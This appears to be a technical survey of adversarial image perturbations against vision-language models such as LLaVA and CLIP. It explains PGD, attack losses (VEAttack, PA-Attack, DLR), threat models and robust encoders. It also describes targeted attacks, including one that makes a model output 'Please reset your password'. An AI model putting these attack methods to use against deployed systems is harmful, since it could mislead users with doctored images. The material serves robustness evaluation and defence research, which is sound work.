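# Measuring the Robustness of Vision-Language Models to Small Adversarial Image Perturbations

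## Vision-language models, small image perturbations and PGD

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and writes text. It can, for example, answer a question about a photograph or write a caption for it. Changes to an image's colour values that are too slight for a person to notice can ruin a VLM's output, a weakness researchers already knew from image classifiers. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) demonstrated this on OpenFlamingo, an open-source VLM, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. By changing each colour value by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, they changed the caption for an image of horses grazing in a field to one about a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

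Researchers call a deliberately altered image of this kind an adversarial example, and the alteration a perturbation. To measure how well a model withstands perturbations, they attack it by searching for the small change to each test image that does the most damage, and then score the model on the altered images. The search method is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the model's own gradients. The score therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on the model, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting robustness results.

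### From pixels to words

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, a VLM whose plain design makes the path from image to text easy to follow. A vision encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into a grid of feature vectors, $Z = g(x)$. A connecting layer, in the first LLaVA a single matrix $W$, converts each feature vector into one of the same length as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model: $H = WZ$. The language model takes these "visual tokens" together with the user's text $q$ and writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole reply $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

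$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x,\, q)$$

LLaVA-1.5, the version used in most of the experiments below, keeps this layout. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes an encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, a small two-layer network in place of the matrix, and Vicuna-7B as the language model. OpenFlamingo connects its parts differently. Its language model has extra cross-attention layers, in which the text supplies the queries and the image features supply the keys and values, so visual information enters at several depths instead of being placed before the text. The difference matters little to an attacker, because in both designs every operation from pixel to word probability is differentiable. Anyone who has the weights can therefore compute how a tiny change in each colour value would raise or lower the probability of a given caption.

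Both models also take their vision encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder map their inputs to vectors in a shared embedding space. Each training batch has $N$ = 32,768 pairs, so $N$ of the $N^2$ possible image-text pairings are real. The training loss raises the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1) of the real pairings and lowers that of the other $N^2 - N$. It multiplies the similarities by a learned scale, capped at 100, before turning them into probabilities. At that cap, a text whose cosine similarity to the image is only 0.05 higher than another text's is favored by odds of about 148 to 1, so a small change in the image vector's direction can reverse a confident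 match.

After this training, a photograph of a dog lies near the sentence "A photo of a dog" in the shared space. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training. It embeds the image and one such sentence for each class, then picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder and discards its text encoder. It takes the grid of features from around the image encoder's last layer, whereas CLIP's classifier uses one vector for the whole image. Liu and colleagues kept the image encoder's weights frozen throughout training. They first trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies. Because the encoder is frozen, VLMs with quite different language models inherit the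 same weaknesses from CLIP, and a researcher can later replace CLIP with a more robust encoder.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one the claim is either impossible or trivial to disprove.

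In the work covered here, the capability is a budget $\varepsilon$ on each colour value. Write the image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ as long as

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The first condition is the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") budget, which limits how much any single value can change. The second keeps the result a valid image. A budget of 1/255 is one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, and 4/255 is four steps. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so the attacker may change all 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values in an image for LLaVA-1.5 at once.

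Researchers keep the perturbation budget small so that the altered image still shows the same thing. The right answer then stays the same, and any new error is the model's fault. Carlini and colleagues concede that such norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to support careful work. They add that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. For VLMs, small budgets are realistic in at least one scenario, described by Schlarmann and Hein, where a third party posts doctored images that honest users then give to their assistants. This attacker needs the change to go unnoticed, whereas a user trying to break his own chatbot's safety rules has no reason to hide it.

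Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, as anyone does with an open-source model. A black-box attacker has neither and must either query the model or build the perturbation on a substitute model. A perturbation built on a substitute can work well when the two models share an encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) optimised images against OpenFlamingo at a budget of 4/255 and tested them on LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures weighted word overlap with human captions and has a minimum of 0, dropped from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the perturbed ones.

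A grey-box attacker falls between the two and knows part of the system, for instance the weights but not the random noise that a defender adds to each image before the model processes it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use "black-box" for an attacker who has the architecture, weights and gradients and lacks only the operations at test time. By the definitions above, that attacker is grey-box, and a defence that withstands the attack has passed a weaker test than a white-box one. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the opposite misuse in papers that claimed white-box security against an attacker who did not know the defence existed. They argue that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

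An untargeted attack aims to make the output wrong in any way, by raising the model's loss $L$ on the correct caption or answer. The giraffe caption came from an attack of this kind. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output and lowers the loss on it. Schlarmann and Hein used targeted attacks to make OpenFlamingo write "Please reset your password" for about 52% of images at a budget of 1/255, and for all of them at 4/255.

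### Projected gradient descent

The attacker now needs to find the allowed $\delta$ that makes $L$ largest. Under a linear approximation, a small perturbation changes the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to colour value $i$. If each $\delta_i$ may be at most $\alpha$ in size, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small the gradient. The loss then rises by about $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$. This may explain why changing each colour value by one step of an 8-bit image can be enough, since hundreds of thousands of tiny gains add up.

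Taking this step once, with $\alpha = \varepsilon$, gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method. But the straight-line approximation holds only close to the starting image, so a better search takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version the standard one. With the limit to valid colour values written out, the update is

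$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps and $y$ the correct output. The projection $\Pi$ returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest value inside it, and the clip does the same for values below 0 or above 1. (The method has "descent" in its name because Mądry and colleagues write it as descent on the negative loss. In a targeted attack the plus sign becomes a minus and the attacker's chosen text replaces $y$.)

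For example, a colour value might start at 100 on the 8-bit scale, with a step size of 1/255, a budget of 4/255 and a gradient that is positive at every step. The budget allows values from 96 to 104.

| Step | Before the step | After the sign step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 101 | 102 | 102 |
| 3 | 102 | 103 | 103 |
| 4 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| 5 | 104 | 105 | 104 |

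The fifth step raises the value to 105, and the projection puts it back at 104. Further steps with a positive gradient leave it there. If the gradient turned negative at step six, the value would drop to 103, because the projection only limits the distance from the original 100. A colour value that began at 253 would stop at 255, the highest valid value, even though the budget would allow 257.

Most versions of PGD start by moving every colour value in the original image to a random point within its allowed range. This random start is nearly the only difference between PGD and an older attack, the Basic Iterative Method. Different starts lead the search to different places, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the result that is worst for the model. The start also affects how far a short run can get. If a value can range from 96 to 104 and starts at 97.4, five upward steps of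 1/255 take it to 102.4, which is still short of the edge. Crossing the whole range takes eight steps.

### Robust accuracy

Let $c(x', y)$ be 1 if the model's output on image $x'$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Robust accuracy on $n$ test images at budget $\varepsilon$ is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} c(x', y_i)$$

where $B_\varepsilon(x_i)$ is the set of all valid images within the budget around $x_i$. The minimum makes this a demanding standard. An image counts as a success only if the model is right on every allowed version of it, and one harmful version among them turns the 1 into a 0. For captions, a graded score takes the place of $c$, and the minimum becomes the lowest score that any allowed image produces.

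Finding this minimum by trying every allowed image is infeasible. At a budget of 1/255, each 8-bit colour value can stay the same, rise by one or fall by one, which gives an image for LLaVA-1.5 up to $3^{338{,}688}$ allowed versions, a number with more than 160,000 digits. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Attacks therefore use a directed search. The search ends at one image, whose score can only equal the minimum or lie above it, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

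Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean images, and PGD finds a harmful version of 50 of those 80 images. The measured robust accuracy is 30%. If a longer search then breaks another 12 images, the figure drops to 18%, and the true value is between 0 and 18%. A successful attack proves that a harmful version of the image exists, and anyone can check this by running the model on it. After a failed attack, there may be no harmful version, or the search may have missed it. The search may have stopped too early or got stuck, or the defence may have made the gradients uninformative without removing the harmful images, a problem called gradient masking.

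Experiments by Mądry and colleagues on small classifiers suggested that the bound PGD gives is close to the true worst case. For a handful of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts each, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though isolated points with much higher loss could exist. On OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model, Schlarmann and Hein used APGD, a variant that adapts its own step size, and saw the CIDEr score fall from 38.57 after ten steps to 7.49 after 5,000. The model and perturbation budget were the same in both runs, so stopping at ten steps would have given a score about five times too high.

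A lower bound requires a proof that no harmful image exists within the budget. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but noted in 2019 that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally infeasible. The robust scores below for VLMs with billions of parameters all come from attacks, so they are upper bounds. A score such as 30% is therefore incomplete unless the attack is named, as in "30% under PGD-10" (PGD with ten steps).

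### Adversarial training, TeCoA and FARE

The main defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. For each batch of images, PGD first looks for harmful perturbations against the current weights, and then an ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the new weights. The procedure is expensive, since ten steps of PGD mean ten extra gradient computations per batch, and it usually costs accuracy on clean images. It also creates a trap for evaluators. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack it met in training, so testing with that same attack is likely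 to overstate its robustness.

One can train a VLM's connecting layer and language model this way, as Malik and colleagues do, or train only its vision encoder. Training only the encoder takes far less compute, and the resulting encoder fits into existing models. Much of the literature uses two such robust encoders, TeCoA and FARE, as reference points.

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). The method treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier and needs labelled images. CLIP's text encoder supplies one embedding for each class name, PGD searches for the perturbation that most weakens the match between the image and its true class, and training adjusts the image encoder to restore the match. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robustness of more than 31 points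 over plain CLIP across ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and 15 other datasets. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), they used only two PGD steps at 1/255, and later studies mostly follow the stronger settings of Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, with ten steps and a different optimiser.

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) is the proposal of Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, and it uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy of the original CLIP encoder, $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$, as a fixed reference and trains a new encoder $\phi$ to minimise

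$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the altered image $z$ whose features lie furthest from CLIP's original features for the clean image $x$, and training moves the features of $z$ closer to those original features. The allowed images include $x$ itself, so a low loss also keeps the new encoder's features for clean images close to the original ones. Fine-tuning takes two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

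The argument for FARE over TeCoA is that it better preserves CLIP's features outside the training task. TeCoA's loss involves only the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, so features for other things can drift. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector, because cosine similarity ignores length, while VLMs use the features unscaled. FARE's loss penalizes changes in both direction and length. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues prove that for any text, the change in cosine similarity is at most twice the distance between the old and new image vectors, divided by the length of the longer one. This proof applies to the single vector in CLIP's shared space, but LLaVA uses the grid of features, so the evidence that FARE works in LLaVA is experimental. When the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 was replaced without retraining the other parts, the clean CIDEr score on COCO, a standard captioning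 dataset, fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE and to 88.3 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

The superscript in a model's name gives its training budget in units of 1/255, so FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ were trained at 4/255, and FARE² and TeCoA² at 2/255. The test budget can differ. For example, researchers also attack FARE² at 4/255. On 13 zero-shot classification datasets, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues measured an average clean accuracy of 73.1% for CLIP, 67.0% for FARE² and 61.1% for FARE⁴. Under attack at 4/255, the order reversed, with 0.0% for CLIP, 20.5% for FARE² and 32.4% for FARE⁴. TeCoA⁴ nearly matched FARE⁴ under attack, at 31.9%, but reached only 54.2% on clean images.

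Clean accuracy falls much more on some datasets than it does on average. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs, the clean accuracy of TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ was roughly 50 and 45 points below that of the original CLIP. It attributes the drop to the brief fine-tuning that both methods use, and proposes adversarial training on web-scale data from the start instead. Malik and colleagues tested encoders trained this way in LLaVA, after training its connecting layer and language model to work with them. Under their strongest attack, at 8/255, the average CIDEr score on two captioning datasets was 41.57 with one such encoder and 13.03 with FARE⁴.

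## Image-text losses against the vision encoder

PGD can maximize any differentiable loss, so a robustness tester has to choose one. The losses that take the least compute use the vision encoder's output and leave out the language model, which has most of the weights. The attacker looks for an image within the allowed perturbation whose features no longer match what it shows, and expects this to cause a wrong classification, caption or answer. Whether it does depends a good deal on the loss.

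### Three objectives

Let $\phi$ be CLIP's image encoder and $\psi$ its text encoder. The class sentences, or prompts, are $t_1,\dots,t_K$, and $t_y$ is the correct one. Write $s_k(x') = \cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t_k))$ for the similarity between the altered image $x'$ and prompt $k$. Write $\beta$ for the logit scale, CLIP's learned multiplier for these similarities. Within the budget, the attacker can try to maximise any of these:

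$$L_{\mathrm{sim}}(x') = -\,s_y(x')$$

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x') = -\log \frac{e^{\beta s_y(x')}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta s_k(x')}}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{emb}}(x') = \big\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The similarity loss $L_{\mathrm{sim}}$ depends only on the correct text. The cross-entropy loss $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, which TeCoA trains against, depends on every prompt in the set. The embedding-distance loss $L_{\mathrm{emb}}$ only pushes the image's embedding away from its clean position, so it requires no text or label. FARE trains against nearly the same loss.

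PGD on the embedding-distance loss needs a random start. At the clean image the distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and PGD starting exactly there would never move.

### A worked example with three prompts

Suppose an image shows a dog and the prompts are for "dog", "wolf" and "cat". The clean similarities are 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20. At a logit scale of 100, the logits are 27, 24 and 20, and the probability of the correct class is

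$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{24}+e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}+e^{-7}} \approx 0.95$$

Now take two altered images, A and B, both within the budget.

| Image | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Probability of dog | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | dog |
| A | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.35 | dog |
| B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 4.02 | wolf |

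Both images lower the similarity to "dog" by 0.05, so the similarity loss is the same for A and B, but only B changes the prediction. The loss does not steer PGD towards B, and if a run ends at A, the model still answers correctly. The evaluator then counts the image as a success for the model, even though B changes the prediction. A pure similarity loss can therefore overstate robustness. It can also understate robustness if someone reports the drop in similarity as damage, because A has that drop but causes no error.

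Images like A are easy to produce. Prompts that share most of their words probably have embeddings that point in similar directions, so moving an image away from one tends to move it away from the others.

The gradients show the difference more exactly. Let $v$ be the image embedding and $u_k$ the embedding of prompt $k$, all scaled to length 1. Then

$$\nabla_v L_{\mathrm{sim}} = -u_y$$

$$\nabla_v L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \beta\,(1-p_y)\sum_{k\neq y} q_k\,(u_k - u_y), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_y}$$

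The similarity loss only pushes the image away from the correct text. Cross-entropy also pushes it towards the incorrect texts, with weights $q_k$ that add up to 1. For the clean dog image, "wolf" gets 98% of the weight and "cat" gets 2%. The push is therefore mostly towards "wolf", the incorrect prompt that needs the smallest gain in similarity to overtake the correct one.

A low-compute diagnostic, such as ten steps of PGD on the encoder at 1/255, has the same weakness if its loss only lowers the similarity to the correct text.

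### Class set, wording and logit scale

Whether an image is adversarial for CLIP depends on the set of prompts. If the evaluator removes "wolf" from the example, the remaining similarities for image B are 0.22 for "dog" and 0.21 for "cat", and CLIP classifies it correctly again. With the other prompts fixed, adding a class cannot raise accuracy, because the correct prompt's similarity must then exceed that of one more prompt. Robust accuracies are therefore hard to compare between a dataset with ten classes and one with a thousand.

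Prompt wording matters because it changes the vectors $u_k$. Suppose rewording the wolf prompt lowers its clean similarity from 0.24 to 0.22. The probability of "dog" rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the factor $1-p_y$ in the gradient becomes about six times smaller, although the image is unchanged. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the smaller factor does not weaken the attack by itself, but the change in the gradient's direction can. Schlarmann and colleagues build each class vector by averaging the embeddings of several prompt templates. An attacker who used a single template would optimise against a slightly different classifier from the one that produces the score.

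The logit scale determines how strongly the attack concentrates on the nearest wrong class. At a scale of 100, the weights for "wolf" and "cat" are 98% and 2%, but at a scale of 1 they are 51% and 49%. With a thousand classes and a low scale, cross-entropy pushes the image towards the average of all the wrong prompts, which is rarely the quickest way to cause an error.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives the limiting case for targeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers. Dividing the logits by a large temperature $T$ has the same effect as a low scale. The cross-entropy gradient then approaches $1/T$ times the gradient of a plain logit loss, which raises the target's logit without regard to the other classes. The factor $1/T$ has no effect if the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The same algebra for an untargeted attack gives something like the similarity loss. The derivation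 assumes that the class vectors sum to roughly zero, which may not hold for CLIP prompts that all begin with the same words.

Someone who omits the scale would therefore run a weaker attack without noticing. This mistake is easy to make because Schlarmann et al. and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* both print TeCoA's loss without the scale.

### Vanishing gradients and the DLR loss

A scale that is too high can instead make the gradient zero. This happens when the correct probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the others to 0. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, traced the apparent success of defensive distillation to this effect. The defence trains a network at temperature $T$ and uses it at temperature 1, which multiplies the inputs to the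 final softmax by $T$. Several standard attacks failed only because this made the gradients zero almost everywhere.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a classifier for small photographs by running 100 steps of PGD with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, nearly all gradient entries were zero and the attack did little. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, even though it leaves every prediction unchanged because the largest logit stays the largest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also rescaled the logits, to attack a defence that weights training images by their distance from a class boundary. It rescaled them only while building the perturbation, then tested the perturbed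 images on the unmodified model.

A margin loss avoids the softmax altogether. With logits $z_k = \beta s_k$, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}} = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the example it is −3 for the clean image, −1 for A and 4 for B. But it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein's Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another difference of logits:

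$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. Any common factor in the logits cancels, so a logit scale of 1 gives the same loss as a scale of 100. The loss is −0.43 for the clean image, −0.33 for A and 0.8 for B.

DLR also has a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

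$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}^{t} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

An evaluator can run it once for each of several likely wrong classes. This helps when the attack cannot reach the wrong class that starts out nearest but can reach another.

The loss made more difference than the search method in Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. The best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47% with the same three losses. On individual models, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so DLR's advantage is mostly that its worst failures are smaller.

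For plain CLIP, vanishing gradients are probably a minor concern. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct label's probability rounds to 1 once its logit leads by about 17, or 0.17 in cosine similarity at a logit scale of 100. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured an average similarity of 0.285 between clean ImageNet images and their labels, so a typical image would reach that point only if its similarity to every other label were below about 0.115. DLR is more useful against a modified model whose logits may have grown, and as a second attempt on images that cross-entropy failed to break. Schlarmann and colleagues use it for such second attempts, computing their zero-shot scores with 100 steps of APGD on cross-entropy and another 100 on the targeted DLR loss. Mao and colleagues had used the weaker untargeted version.

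The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four, so neither works for a yes-or-no task. Free text has no fixed list of classes, so attacks on captions use losses on the generated words instead.

### What each loss damages

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured where attacked images end up in CLIP's embedding space. It ran PGD with different losses on 10,000 ImageNet images and calculated the average cosine similarity between each attacked image and its clean version, its class label and a detailed caption written by another VLM.

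| Loss used in the attack | Clean image | Label | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Cross-entropy over class prompts | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Embedding distance | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| CLIP's contrastive loss over captions | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

Each attack most worsens the quantity its own loss measures. The embedding-distance attack moves the image embedding by far the furthest from its clean position, but leaves it closer to its label than the cross-entropy attack does. Like the similarity loss, the table leaves out similarities to wrong labels, so it can't show how many predictions flipped.

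*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted flipped predictions on 12 classification datasets, using a smaller CLIP model at 4/255. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% on clean images to 12.3% under the embedding-distance attack and 1.3% under cross-entropy over class prompts. Running only the embedding-distance attack, which uses no text, would have overstated robust accuracy by a factor of about nine. On ImageNet, accuracy was 12.1% under the embedding-distance attack and 0.4% under cross-entropy.

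The order reversed for captions. Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with a similarity loss that took its text from the user's instruction, which lowered the CIDEr score on COCO from 115.5 to 41.8. The embedding-distance attack lowered it to 25.2. A caption request contains little information about the image, which may be why moving away from that text did less damage. Text helps an attack when it names the content that the score tests. When the evaluator doesn't know the task in advance, a text-free loss is a reasonable substitute.

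### VEAttack and the choice of patch tokens

The features LLaVA reads are a grid of patch tokens, one for each square into which CLIP's encoder cuts the image (256 squares for an image of 224 by 224 pixels). All the losses so far instead use the single vector for the whole image, which comes from the class token. This token collects information from the patches. An attack on it therefore damages LLaVA only through side effects on the patch tokens.

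VEAttack aims at the patches directly. With $g(x)$ for the grid of patch tokens, it uses PGD to maximise

$$L_{\mathrm{VE}}(x') = -\cos\big(g(x'),\, g(x)\big)$$

This needs the encoder's weights and the clean image, but no question, label, text encoder or language model. Mei and colleagues call the setting grey-box for that reason.

They give a theoretical argument for the choice. If an attack shifts the class token, the shift in the patch tokens is at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as large, where $n$ is the number of patches. With 256 patches, the factor is 0.19. The proof covers only one encoder layer and assumes that attention is spread almost evenly over the patches, so it is better read as a rough explanation than as a guarantee.

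The experiments are stronger evidence. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a pixel budget of 2/255, a cosine attack on the class token reduced the CIDEr score on COCO to 43.6. Attacking the class and patch tokens together reduced it to 22.0, and attacking only the patch tokens reduced it to 10.8. At 4/255 the three scores were 25.5, 10.5 and 7.1. The attacks ranked in the same order on question answering and object recognition. Including the class token made the attack weaker, presumably because part of the fixed pixel budget went to changing a vector that LLaVA never uses.

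The advantage of targeting patch tokens depended on the loss, however. When Mei and colleagues replaced cosine similarity on the patches with Euclidean distance, the COCO score at 4/255 was 39.6, a weaker attack than the distance loss on the class token, which gave 25.2. They suggest that Euclidean distance can concentrate the change in a few dimensions to which the connecting layer barely responds. On VQAv2, a dataset of general questions about images, a loss based on Kullback-Leibler divergence was more effective than cosine similarity, lowering the score at 4/255 to 33.2% compared with 38.4%.

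The main test used 100 PGD steps with a step size of 1/255, budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and 500 images per dataset. The models were LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes and OpenFlamingo-9B. Averaged over the three models at 4/255, the score fell by 94.5% on COCO captions and 92.9% on Flickr30k, another captioning dataset. It fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in the image, and by 45.2% on VQAv2. The paper's abstract gives 75.7% as the result for question answering in general and omits the smaller drop on VQAv2.

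That smaller drop is due more to the attack than to the model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, VQAv2 accuracy was 38.4% under VEAttack, while Schlarmann and colleagues reduced it to 0.0% with a series of attacks on the whole model. For TextVQA, the figures were 10.1% and 0.0%. An attack that doesn't use the question may damage features that aren't needed to answer it.

VEAttack does have two advantages over attacks on the whole model. One altered image works for every task. An image that APGD had optimised against VQAv2 answers lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 25.3%, better than VEAttack, but left a CIDEr score of 58.5 on captions, where VEAttack left 7.1. It is also cheaper. For the full COCO test set, Mei and colleagues estimate 8.5 hours, compared with 41.9 hours for Schlarmann and Hein's ensemble of attacks, which reached a score of 3.1. (Their claim of an eightfold saving compares a VEAttack run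 with half the steps and twice the budget.)

The text-free loss has a further weakness against robust encoders. At 8/255, LLaVA with the FARE encoder had a CIDEr score of 48.6 on images that Mei and colleagues built on FARE itself, but only 25.1 on images built on the TeCoA encoder. An attacker with the exact encoder should do at least as well as one with a substitute, so the direct attack missed images that were much more harmful. A likely reason is that FARE was trained with almost the same objective as the attack, which made it especially resistant to that attack.

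### PA-Attack

In *PA-Attack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to fix another limitation of VEAttack. A loss that only pushes an image's features away from their original values tends to concentrate on a few patch tokens. A caption may then get the main object wrong but keep other details, and the model can still answer questions about those details correctly. PA-Attack adds a target for the features to move toward.

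To find one, the attacker runs 3,000 unrelated COCO images through the encoder, compresses their features and sorts them into 20 clusters. The average features of a cluster form a prototype. For each test image, the attacker picks the prototype least similar to it. The attack then maximises

$$L_{\mathrm{PA}}(x') = \sum_{j} w_j\Big[-\cos\big(g_j(x'), g_j(x)\big) + \lambda \cos\big(g_j(x'), p_j\big)\Big]$$

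where $j$ runs over the patches, $p_j$ is the prototype's feature at patch $j$ and $\lambda$ is 1. The weights $w_j$ are larger for patches that receive more attention from the class token in the encoder's middle layer. Because attention shifts as the image changes, the attack runs 50 steps, recomputes the weights on the altered image and runs another 100.

The budgets, models and five datasets are the same as for VEAttack. The table gives averages over the three models at 4/255. POPE consists of questions about whether a given object is in the image, and its F1 score combines precision and recall.

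| Dataset and score | Clean | VEAttack | PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, CIDEr | 104.8 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Flickr30k, CIDEr | 71.6 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 33.3 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| VQAv2, accuracy | 66.2 | 36.3 | 33.2 |
| POPE, F1 | 78.1 | 49.0 | 35.8 |

Averaged over models and datasets, PA-Attack reduced scores by 75.1% and VEAttack by 68.4%. Part of this gap comes from PA-Attack running 150 steps instead of VEAttack's 100. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 150 steps in both cases, PA-Attack's components raised the reduction from 77.9% to 86.3% on TextVQA and from 48.8% to 56.4% on VQAv2. They added only about two points on the two captioning datasets, where the attack without them had already removed most of the score.

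Choosing the prototype carefully seems to matter less than having a target at all. When Mei and colleagues used the average of the guidance images instead of the least similar prototype, the mean reduction over three datasets fell only from 82.9% to 81.8%. Prototypes from scanned documents or science diagrams worked almost as well as those from photographs. A target too close to the original image lowered the mean reduction to 61.4%, because the two parts of the loss then conflicted.

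PA-Attack's scores are still only upper bounds on the worst-case score. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the POPE score was 29.6 at 2/255 and 33.6 at 4/255. Every image allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so on the same test images the worst-case score can't rise as the budget grows. The search at 4/255 must have missed allowed images that would have lowered the score further.

Among robust encoders, PA-Attack's advantage over VEAttack was largest on TeCoA. With TeCoA, LLaVA's COCO score was 43.9 under VEAttack and 25.8 under PA-Attack. With FARE, the scores were 51.1 and 47.5. Mei and colleagues don't state the budget for this comparison. They also tested two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, at 8/255 with 300 steps, and found an average reduction of 38.0%. Most of the datasets were different, so this result is weak evidence about whether the newer models are more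 robust.

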